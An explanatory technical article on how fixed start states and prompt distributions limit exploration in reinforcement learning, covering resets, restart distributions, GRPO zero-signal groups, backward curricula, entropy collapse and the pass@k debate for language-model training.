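# Fixed start states in reinforcement learning: how they narrow exploration and what widens it

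## Start states, prompts and the trade-off between exploring and exploiting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Researchers have long used it for games and robots, and since about 2022 it has also been a common stage in training large language models, which write text piece by piece. Usually all attempts begin from one fixed set of starting points, such as the opening position of a game, a table with objects laid out for a robot arm, or a list of mathematics problems. The program then practices only in the situations it reaches from those points, and mostly in the ones it reaches often.

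In a maze, the *state* is the square the learner stands on, and an *action* is a step in one of four directions. The *reward* is a number the learner receives after each action, here 1 for stepping through the exit and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete attempt, and an episode sampled from the policy is a *rollout*. The *start distribution* gives the probability of beginning in each state. In an ordinary maze, the entrance has probability 1.

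The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual notation. Each episode begins in a state $s_0$ drawn from the start distribution $\rho_0$. At each step, the learner draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, and the environment draws the next state from $p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The *state visitation* is how often the current policy reaches each state over many episodes. A corner of the maze that the policy reaches once in ten thousand episodes has a visitation close to zero, so the learner gets almost no practice there.

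### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the state is "The color of the sky", the model picks "is", and the new state is "The color of the sky is". The start state is the prompt alone, so the start distribution is the distribution of prompts. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit.

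Two things differ from the maze. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out, the environment adds no chance of its own, so all the randomness sits in the policy. And text only grows. Two corridors of a maze can meet at the same junction, but once a response to a prompt has taken a different token it never rejoins the path it left. The states therefore form a tree under each prompt, and exactly one path leads to each partial response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $\mathcal{D}(x)$ for the probability of drawing it, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The chance of visiting a state is then a plain product:

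$$P(x, y_{<t}) = \mathcal{D}(x) \prod_{u<t} \pi(y_u \mid x, y_{<u}).$$

If a useful partial solution depends on twenty choices, and the model gets each one right half the time, it reaches that solution from the prompt about once in a million responses.

The reward normally arrives all at once. In the formulation of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every earlier token earns zero and the whole reward falls on the end marker. Where the task has a checkable answer, a program called a *verifier* supplies the reward, usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, state its objective as

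$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)].$$

$J$ is the average score the verifier gives when we repeatedly draw a prompt and sample a response from the policy. With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is the policy's success rate over the training prompts. A policy that solves each problem by one memorised route scores the same as a policy with five different routes, if both always succeed.

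### Exploring and exploiting

Suppose the maze learner has found a long way to the exit. Taking that route again is *exploitation*, which collects a reward the learner already knows how to get. Trying an unvisited corridor is *exploration*, which usually fails but is the only way to find a shorter route. In a programming example from Orney and colleagues, a model tries to solve a problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from stored answers to smaller subproblems, and its first few programs fail their tests. A model that follows reward alone may return to exhaustive search, which is familiar but scales badly, before it has written one working program that uses dynamic programming.

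Language models explore mainly by sampling: the policy gives a probability to every token, and the system draws at random instead of always taking the likeliest. How much exploration this produces depends on how spread out the probabilities are, and *policy entropy* measures that spread. For a state $s$ and vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$,

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi(v \mid s) \log \pi(v \mid s).$$

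With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is $\log 4$, about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one token has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.17, and when one token is certain it is zero. A fast fall towards zero during training is called *entropy collapse*. But entropy measures token choices and can mislead about anything larger. Yang and colleagues note that a model can produce many differently worded solutions that all follow one strategy.

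A second measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k for that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large $k$ is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all. The two can rank models differently. On a test of two problems, a model that solves each one 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 above 99%. A model that always solves the first problem and never the second scores 50% on both measures. The second model scores higher under the RLVR objective, which is pass@1 on the training prompts.

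### Learning from a group of responses

To improve the policy, a training method has to judge whether a response was better or worse than expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and this network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The *advantage* of response $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

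$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely in their contexts if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the advantage GRPO assigns to each response. If $m$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, each correct one gets $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$ and each incorrect one gets $-\sqrt{m/(G-m)}$. In a group of 16 split evenly, these values are $+1$ and $-1$. If only one of the 16 is correct, it gets about $+3.9$ and each incorrect one gets about $-0.26$. So GRPO reinforces a rare success strongly, once the model has sampled one.

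If all sixteen responses fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The gradient for that prompt is a sum of terms, each multiplied by its advantage, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all sixteen succeed, and both cases are called *zero-signal groups*. Cai and colleagues limit this claim to the part of the update driven by reward, because if a system also penalises drift from the original model, that penalty still applies. Losing the signal matters more when every response fails, since the model may need to learn from exactly the prompts it never solves but has little left to learn from those it always solves.

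How often does this happen? With independent responses, all $G$ succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that a group carries signal is what remains:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

This is pass@k at $k = G$, less the chance that every response is right.

| Success rate per response, $p$ | Chance of signal, $G = 16$ | Chance of signal, $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
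| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |

*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) puts the chance that a group carries signal at one half or better for every $p$ between about 0.08 and 0.92, even with groups of only eight. But when $p$ is small, the chance is close to $Gp$, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate yields signal about a tenth as often. At $p = 0.001$ the learner needs on average about 63 groups of sixteen, or about a thousand responses, to get one that contains a success. Even a long run of failures doesn't show that a problem is hopeless. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 1.16%. At that rate, roughly one in six groups of sixteen would carry signal.

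### What is fixed and what moves

People who complain about "fixed starts" can conflate three different things. The first is the list of prompts. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system, used about 17,000 mathematics problems, drawing 512 at a time and generating 16 responses to each. Every episode in such a run begins at one of those prompts, however long the run lasts.

The list of prompts is separate from the rule for drawing from it. Song and colleagues write $D$ for the set of prompts and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution over it, which they take to be uniform. An engineer can change the rule without changing the list, for instance by drawing hard problems more often as the model improves. *DAPO* also changes which prompts count toward training, without adding new ones, by throwing out zero-signal groups and sampling replacements.

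The states the policy visits after the prompt shift throughout training, even if the list and the rule stay the same. For example, a model might open half its responses to a geometry problem with coordinates and half with similar triangles. If coordinates succeed more often and training raises their share to 95%, the partial solutions that follow from similar triangles fall from half of the model's practice on that problem to 5%, though the prompt hasn't changed. Anyone who attributes narrow exploration to a fixed start therefore has to separate the effect of the start from the effect of the policy's own choices, which determine the states it visits next.

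### Resets and what they cost

A *reset* begins an episode from a chosen state instead of one drawn from the start distribution. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) formally defines the ability to reset as placing the learner in any given state at any step and running the policy from there. Much of reinforcement learning theory, and standard methods such as PPO, do not assume this ability and have the learner begin every episode from an initial state.

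The reset assumption is easy to satisfy for text because the state is a string of tokens. Resetting to the middle of a solution means giving the model the prompt followed by the first part of the solution. The computer processes those tokens once and can then repeat the reset exactly, any number of times. This only requires a partial solution worth starting from.

Physical objects are harder to copy. In robotics papers, "reset" often just means putting the scene back to its starting layout. This takes almost no effort in simulation, but on a real robot somebody usually has to rearrange the table by hand. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, simulated what happens when these resets become rare. They trained two robot policies on pick-and-place tasks and restored the scene after every task, after every 4 or after every 32. As resets became rarer, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 65%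 to 37% to 0%, and SpatialVLA's fell from 65% to 25% to 2%. Objects scattered as the tasks went on and eventually lay beyond the arm's reach, so no attempt could earn any reward. In a later test, the arm returned to its home position between tasks. Adding a scripted check that restored the scene whenever an object had become unreachable then raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64% at the longest interval.

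Some laboratories have automated resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents improve policies on real robots, the robot restores its own workspace through programmed movements. For delicate jobs such as inserting a pin, it resets straight to the start of the hardest phase.

Live websites are also hard to train on because an agent that practises on a real shop or forum changes things for other people, and it can't undo a message that somebody has already read. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, add that sites may forbid or block automated visitors. In *WebHarbor*'s (2026) experiments, bot detection stopped about 38% of the tasks in one live-web benchmark, and changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in another out of date. Both teams train on copies of websites, which they can reset to a known state. Chae and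 colleagues used a coding agent to build theirs, which took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost an average of $3.60 per site. Human annotators who reviewed a sample of the tasks found that the automatic checker had judged success correctly only 76% of the time. The most common cause of errors was an imperfect reset, which left the database with different random contents from those the checker expected.

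## Why the start distribution decides where a policy improves

Resets take little effort for text and a great deal for robots. In both cases, they let the policy practice in states it would seldom reach on its own. The formula for the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its expected reward fastest, shows why this practice helps. PPO and GRPO both estimate a version of this direction from rollouts.

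A chain of 20 choices illustrates the formula. At each step the learner picks one of two actions, one right and one wrong. Its only feedback is a reward after the last step, which is 1 if all 20 choices were right and 0 otherwise. State 1 is the beginning, state 2 follows one right choice, and so on up to state 20, where one choice remains. A policy that chooses at random succeeds from state 1 once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 tries on average, and from state 20 once in two tries.

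### How visits weight the gradient

Let $\rho$ be the start distribution and $d_\rho^\pi(s)$ the state visitation, here the expected number of visits to state $s$ in one episode. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give the gradient as

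$$\nabla J_\rho(\pi) = \sum_s d_\rho^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Each state contributes one term to the update, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. A state that the policy never reaches from its start states therefore adds nothing, no matter how much reward a better action there would bring.

Suppose the policy for the chain is a table with separate entries for each state. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its $Q$ exceeds the policy's average in that state. At state 20, the correct action has an advantage of 1/2 because it raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, but a random policy reaches that state on average once in 524,288 episodes. Every episode visits state 1, but the correct action there raises the chance of success from one in 1,048,576 to one in 524,288. Visitation probability times advantage is $2^{-20}$ in every state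 from 1 to 20. If episodes begin at state 20 instead, the product there is 1/2, about half a million times larger.

Those figures apply to a learner that can compute the gradient exactly. A learner that estimates it from rollouts gets only zeros at first. With GRPO and groups of sixteen, it would take about 65,536 groups on average to get one that contained a success. Kakade and Langford point out that an estimate of zero is then close to the gradient's true size but gives no useful information about its direction. In their chain, two of the three actions lead back and one leads forward, and with 50 states a random policy needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal.

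A policy can also nearly stop visiting a state that it used to visit often. Kakade and Langford simulated gradient ascent on a two-state task in which the policy initially spent 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. The policy learned to stay in the first state, so it visited the second less and learned more slowly there. The share of time in the second state fell to as little as one part in ten million, and the average reward stayed nearly flat for a long time, even though the start had not changed and both states had been easy to reach.

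### Restart distributions and conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford proposed training from a *restart distribution* $\mu$ that differs from $\rho$, the start distribution used to evaluate the policy. The designer chooses $\mu$ to cover states that seem worth practising, ideally a wide spread of them. The learner improves $J_\mu$, its expected reward when starting from $\mu$, although the goal is still a high $J_\rho$. In the chain, a random policy that starts equally often from each of the 20 states succeeds about once in 20 tries.

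Their algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, repeats a short loop. It looks for an alternative policy $\pi'$ that picks better actions than $\pi$ on average, over the states that $\pi$ visits when it starts from $\mu$. That average is the *policy advantage*, $\mathbb{A}$. If $\mathbb{A}$ is below a tolerance, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it mixes a little of the alternative into the current policy:

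$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

Mixing the two policies makes the method conservative. The alternative is better on average over the states that the *current* policy visits. A full switch would change which states the policy visits, and the alternative may choose badly in some of the new ones.

The improvement bound makes this precise. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much, and rewards beyond roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps hardly matter. Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and $R$, the largest single reward, and visitation becomes a discounted share of time. If $c$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that $\pi'$ has in any single state, then

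$$J_\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_\mu(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma c}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The gain is the policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$ times the step size $\alpha$, minus a penalty for the shift in visited states. For small steps the penalty grows with the square of $\alpha$, so a small enough step always helps if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. Choosing $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. Since the reward cannot exceed $R$, the loop must end after at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the number of states or on $\mu$.

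The quality of the final policy does depend on $\mu$. Suppose no alternative has a policy advantage above $\varepsilon$, and let $\pi^\star$ be an optimal policy. Then

$$J_\rho(\pi^\star) - J_\rho(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_s \frac{d_\rho^{\pi^\star}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

In the chain, a random policy that always starts from state 1 has almost no policy advantage available. Summed over an episode without discounting, the available advantage is $20/2^{20}$, or about 0.00002, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop immediately and return the random policy. With starts spread evenly over the 20 states, the available advantage is about 0.1, so the algorithm would begin updating the policy.

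### The distribution mismatch coefficient

The last factor in that bound is the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state divided by the probability that a training episode starts there, taken at the state where this ratio is largest. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call it the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. Ignoring discounting, an optimal policy for the chain spends a twentieth of its time in each state. If training starts are spread evenly, the coefficient is 1. If state 20 gets only 0.1% of the starts and the other states share the rest, the coefficient is 50. If every episode starts at state 1, the other states have a start probability of zero and the coefficient is infinite.

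For a tabular policy whose entries are the action probabilities themselves, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of updates proportional to

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\max_s \frac{d_\rho^{\pi^\star}(s)}{\mu(s)}\right)^2,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A coefficient of 50 thus multiplies the guaranteed number of updates by 2,500, and an infinite one leaves no guarantee. These are upper limits, and training may well need fewer updates.

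Most policies use a *softmax*, which turns unrestricted scores into probabilities. For softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that plain gradient ascent eventually reaches the optimum if the training distribution gives every state a positive probability. They left open whether it does when some states have probability zero. To also guarantee a rate of convergence, they add a penalty that keeps every action's probability away from zero. That guarantee again depends on the square of the mismatch coefficient.

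A better proof could not remove the coefficient for ordinary gradient ascent. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain with four actions per state in which the policy chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time. The gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though the policy is still far from optimal. This holds even for exact gradients, so more rollouts would not fix it.

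A different update rule avoids this problem in theory. The *natural policy gradient* rescales each update to cancel the effect of how often states are visited, so the change at a state depends only on the advantages there. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact advantages, it needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, whatever the start distribution. In the chain, it would correct state 20 first, because the largest advantage is there. But a learner that always starts at state 1 has to visit state 20 to measure that advantage, and it gets there only once in 524,288 episodes on average.

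### Learning the chain backwards

If training starts at the end of the chain and moves backward, the number of episodes needed no longer grows exponentially with the chain's length. From state 20, a random choice succeeds half the time, so the learner soon finds the right action. Episodes then begin at state 19. The policy has already learned what to do at state 20, so only the choice at state 19 is random, and the success rate is again one half. The same holds as the start moves back to each earlier state.

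The table compares this with the other starts, assuming that one success is enough to learn every choice that led to it. Real learners need more than one, which raises all three figures.

| Where episodes begin | Success rate of a random policy | Expected tries to learn all 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always state 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Any of the 20 states, equally often | about 1 in 20 | at most about 430 |
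| State 20, then 19, and so on back to 1 | 1 in 2 from state 20 | 40 |

A twenty-first choice would double the figure in the first row and add two to the figure in the last. The backward schedule still reduces the number of tries when the policy sometimes gets learned choices wrong. It takes about 44 tries if the policy gets each learned choice right 99% of the time, and about 130 at 90%, because errors in later choices spoil some attempts that began correctly.

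*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a general condition for this kind of reduction. If learning the whole task directly takes $N$ samples, and each of $K$ stages takes only the $K$-th root of $N$, then training in stages takes exponentially fewer samples. The chain meets this condition exactly, since the twentieth root of 1,048,576 is 2, and 20 stages at 2 tries each take 40 tries. The reduction is smaller for tasks whose stages need more samples than that.

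The backward schedule is an old algorithm. *Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues) chooses the policy for the last time step first, then the one for the step before it, and so on. For each step, the designer supplies a distribution of start states, which should resemble the states that a good policy visits at that step. The learned policy scores at most $T\varepsilon + Td$ below any comparison policy whose state visits differ from the supplied distributions by an average distance $d$. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed at each one, and total reward is scaled to between 0 and 1. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with $T$.

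Supplying those distributions can mean supplying much of the answer. Bagnell and colleagues consider tasks in which the learner sees only part of the state and must act only on what it currently sees. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Yet their algorithm finds it in polynomial time when given the best policy's state distribution. In the chain, the corresponding information is the list of states 2 to 20, and anyone who can write down state 20 already knows 19 of the 20 right choices.

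A rough choice of start states still helps. To make a simulated two-legged robot walk, Bagnell and colleagues took start states from an existing, mediocre controller and learned a policy with 31% lower cost per step than that controller. In a small maze, they first spread the start states evenly and got a policy that needed 55 steps in total, summed over all the cells. When they then chose start states according to how often that policy visited them, the total fell to 48. The best possible policy with unlimited memory needs 39.

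*RTPO* (2026) applies the same order to language-model agents that act over several turns. It trains the last turn first and freezes each turn once trained. Its convergence proof assumes finitely many states and sufficient exploration at every turn, including the later ones.

### The ideal optimum stays the same

Still, the start distribution is not part of the definition of a good policy. In any Markov decision process, a single policy is best from every state at once. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove this standard theorem in the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*. If a policy is optimal for one start distribution, it must be optimal from every state that distribution can draw, because otherwise the policy that is best everywhere would beat it. So if two start distributions cover the same states, an optimal policy for one is optimal for the other, even if one draws a certain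 state half the time and the other draws it once in a million episodes.

The same reasoning explains why a designer can add start states without compromising the original goal. A policy that is optimal both from the prompts and from a set of partial solutions is also optimal from the prompts alone. The choice of starts affects what the policy learns with limited time and samples, and for the chain it determines whether learning takes 40 tries or a million.

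*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) tests resets in MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. PPO with resets early in training learned a better policy than PPO without them, and it still did better when both ran from the ordinary start. This result matches what the theory predicts, though one simple task is weak evidence about others.

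The theorem assumes that the policy class contains a policy that is best from every state. Kakade and Langford warn that if the class is restricted, its best policy for $\mu$ can be poor for $\rho$. Suppose states 1 and 20 of the chain look identical to the policy but require opposite actions. If all episodes start at state 1, the best available policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability in those states and succeeds a quarter of the time. If starts are spread evenly over the 20 states, every attempt depends on the choice at state 20, but only the one in twenty that starts at state 1 depends on the choice there. The best policy then always takes the action that is right at state 20 and wrong at state 1, so it never succeeds from state 1. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some of the original start distribution into $\mu$, which at least keeps the final goal in the training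 objective. In this example, the original starts would need to make up a large share of the mixture.

### Resets to states the learner has already seen

To use a restart distribution, somebody must choose the states in advance. A *local simulator* is a weaker form of access that lets the learner return to any state it has already encountered and continue from there. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that language models have this access by default.

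Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this access makes learning possible under unusually weak conditions. The learner needs a set of candidate value functions, one of which correctly predicts the best achievable reward from every state and action. The task must also have low *coverability*, meaning that some single distribution over states and actions covers the visits of every possible policy to within a modest factor $C$. The learner need not know this distribution. Their algorithm, SimGolf, then finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, using a number of samples that grows with $C^2$, the fifth power of the episode length, $1/\varepsilon^4$ and the logarithm of the number of candidates. The resulting policy runs without resets.

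The resets help SimGolf check its candidate value functions. A correct value function must equal the reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over all possible next states. The learner cannot tell an error in the candidate from the environment's randomness by observing a single next state. Resets let it repeat the same action from the same state many times and average the outcomes. Earlier methods without resets needed a much richer set of candidate functions. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their two conditions are not enough without resets. SimGolf also takes too much computation to run in practice, and their faster algorithm, RVFS, needs stronger conditions.

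The specific benefit that SimGolf draws from resets disappears in text, because the next state is certain and there is no randomness to average out. Coverability is also a problem, because the factor $C$ depends on where wrong choices lead. If every wrong choice in the chain leads into one shared corridor of dead ends, each step has only two possible states and $C$ is at most 4. Agarwal and colleagues note that older exploration algorithms, which record what they have tried and head for what they haven't, solve such chains efficiently even from a single start. But in the tree of possible responses, different wrong choices lead to different states. The last step of the chain then has over a million combinations of state and action, and some policy reaches each of them with certainty, so $C$ is also over a million.

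Only one of the 1,048,576 complete sequences earns a reward, and each episode tests one sequence, wherever it begins. If the final reward is the only information, no algorithm can find the right sequence in fewer than about half a million tries on average, even with resets to earlier states. Resets can help only if something identifies a partial solution as promising before the episode ends, or if someone supplies a good one.

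*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows a related limit for learners that have a set of candidate policies but no candidate value functions. In some tasks with low coverability, such a learner needs exponentially many samples, even if it can query any state it can name. A restart distribution with good coverage doesn't always suffice. In one of the paper's constructions, a quarter of the restarts land in useful states and another quarter in decoy states, which can't be reached from the real start and have reversed rewards. The remaining half land in states that give a reward half the time at random. Every sequence of actions then earns a reward exactly half the time, so the learner gets no information from the restarts. In tasks where a small number of hidden states generate all the observations, a learner with both well-spread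 restarts and a local simulator can succeed with a polynomial number of samples. The hard constructions show that wide coverage can mislead a learner if it includes states that never occur in use, but they are worst cases designed to defeat any algorithm and don't show how often real tasks behave this way.

### When states share parameters

The argument from visitation applies most strictly to a tabular policy, where each state has its own entries and an update at one state does not affect the others. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state. An unvisited state still adds no term to the gradient, but the terms from visited states change the shared parameters, which also changes the policy's behaviour in unvisited states. The network can therefore learn about a state without visiting it.

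In the most favourable case, the right action is the same at all 20 states in the chain, and the policy has one parameter for the probability of choosing it. Training from state 20 alone then teaches the right choice at all 20 states, including the 19 that the learner never visited. Sharing the parameter does not help a learner that starts at state 1 with a random policy reach its first success, which still takes 1,048,576 tries on average, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A better initial policy helps much more. If earlier training has already raised the probability of the right choice to 90% at each state, the success rate from state 1 is 12%, and a fixed start is hardly an obstacle.

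Agarwal and colleagues analyze the natural policy gradient for policies that score actions by a weighted sum of features. Errors from limited samples depend on how well the training states cover the features that matter in the states an optimal policy visits. A suitable start distribution can keep this coverage factor polynomial in the number of features, however many states there are. The distribution mismatch coefficient multiplies only the error that remains because the features cannot represent the values exactly, so it drops out if the features are perfect. Otherwise, a small error on the training states can still be a large error in states that training rarely starts from.

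When a large network learns its own features, nobody can determine this coverage from a list of start states. Two prompts that look unrelated may use the same features, so that training on one improves the other. But training on one may make the other worse if the policy represents them similarly and they need opposite actions, as with states 1 and 20 in the restricted example.

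## How repeated training on the same prompts narrows what a model samples

A policy can also narrow in states it visits constantly, including the prompt where every episode begins. If a problem has two correct solutions, ordinary policy-gradient training tends to strengthen the one the model already samples more often, and the gap between their probabilities widens with each update.

### One update with two correct solutions

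Suppose a model gives one of three responses to a prompt. Solution A is correct and has a probability of 0.4. Solution B is also correct but has a probability of only 0.1, and a wrong answer takes the remaining 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong answer has −0.5. The policy is a softmax over three scores, called *logits*. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, prove that if each response has its own logit, a policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes that logit by

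$$\Delta z(y) = \eta\,\pi(y)\,A(y).$$

With a step size of 1, this gives:

| Response | Probability before | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution A | 0.4 | +0.20 | 0.497 |
| Correct solution B | 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.107 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.396 |

The correct solutions A and B earn the same reward and both become more likely, but the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from 4 to about 4.65. The factor $\pi(y)$ causes this, because A is sampled four times as often as B and so gets four times as much reinforcement.

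If training continues in small steps, B's probability peaks just under 11% and then falls. It drops below its original 10% when about 81% of responses are correct. By the time 99% are correct, A's probability is about 96% and B's is about 3%. The success rate, which is all the RLVR objective measures, rises throughout.

The natural policy gradient avoids this bias because its updates depend only on the advantages. A and B would gain equally, so their ratio would stay at 4. Cui and colleagues note that it is rarely used to train language models because it requires a lot of computation.

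This calculation does not depend on where the episode began. The three responses could be three ways to continue a half-finished proof, and the update would be the same whether the model had written the first half itself or a reset had supplied it. A short list of prompts concentrates many updates on the same few states, but training from a wider set of start states would still favour the likelier correct continuation at each of them. This counts against the claim, made for a training method called CURE, that static start states cause entropy collapse.

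### Entropy collapse

Entropy doesn't fall at every such step. In the example it first rises slightly, from 0.943 to 0.953, because the likeliest response is wrong and loses probability. Later it falls, to about 0.20 at a success rate of 99%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the general pattern: entropy falls when the likely responses earn the reward and rises when the unlikely ones do. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance:

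$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\; \pi(y)A(y)\big).$$

They tracked both sides of this relation while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the two curves had similar shapes. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. A few tokens had far more influence than the rest. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens by covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

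To see how general the collapse is, Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They added no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Entropy fell towards zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in validation accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy $R$ closely followed

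$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of $b - a$.

Cui and colleagues interpret this as the policy trading entropy for reward until no entropy is left. The fit is good, but it can't establish that low entropy causes the plateau, because accuracy and entropy both change fastest early in training and then level off. They also acknowledge that researchers who used other starting models or off-policy data saw different entropy patterns.

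A causal link is plausible, however. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), policy entropy limits the size of the policy gradient, so updates shrink as entropy falls. In the example with A and B, the update to A's logit at a success rate of 99% is about a twentieth of the first one. A policy that samples one solution almost every time therefore changes slowly. More severe entropy collapse also went with worse calibration in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), meaning that the model's confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy.

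### The pass@k debate

Lower entropy would do little harm if the model lost only wrong responses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked this by comparing models trained with RLVR to the *base models* they started from. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks. The trained models were better at $k = 1$, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

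The same thing happened on the training problems. In one of the group's own runs, pass@1 on these problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A histogram for Minerva shows how both can happen. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had no successes.

Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 also improved pass@k slightly. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model made pass@128 much worse.

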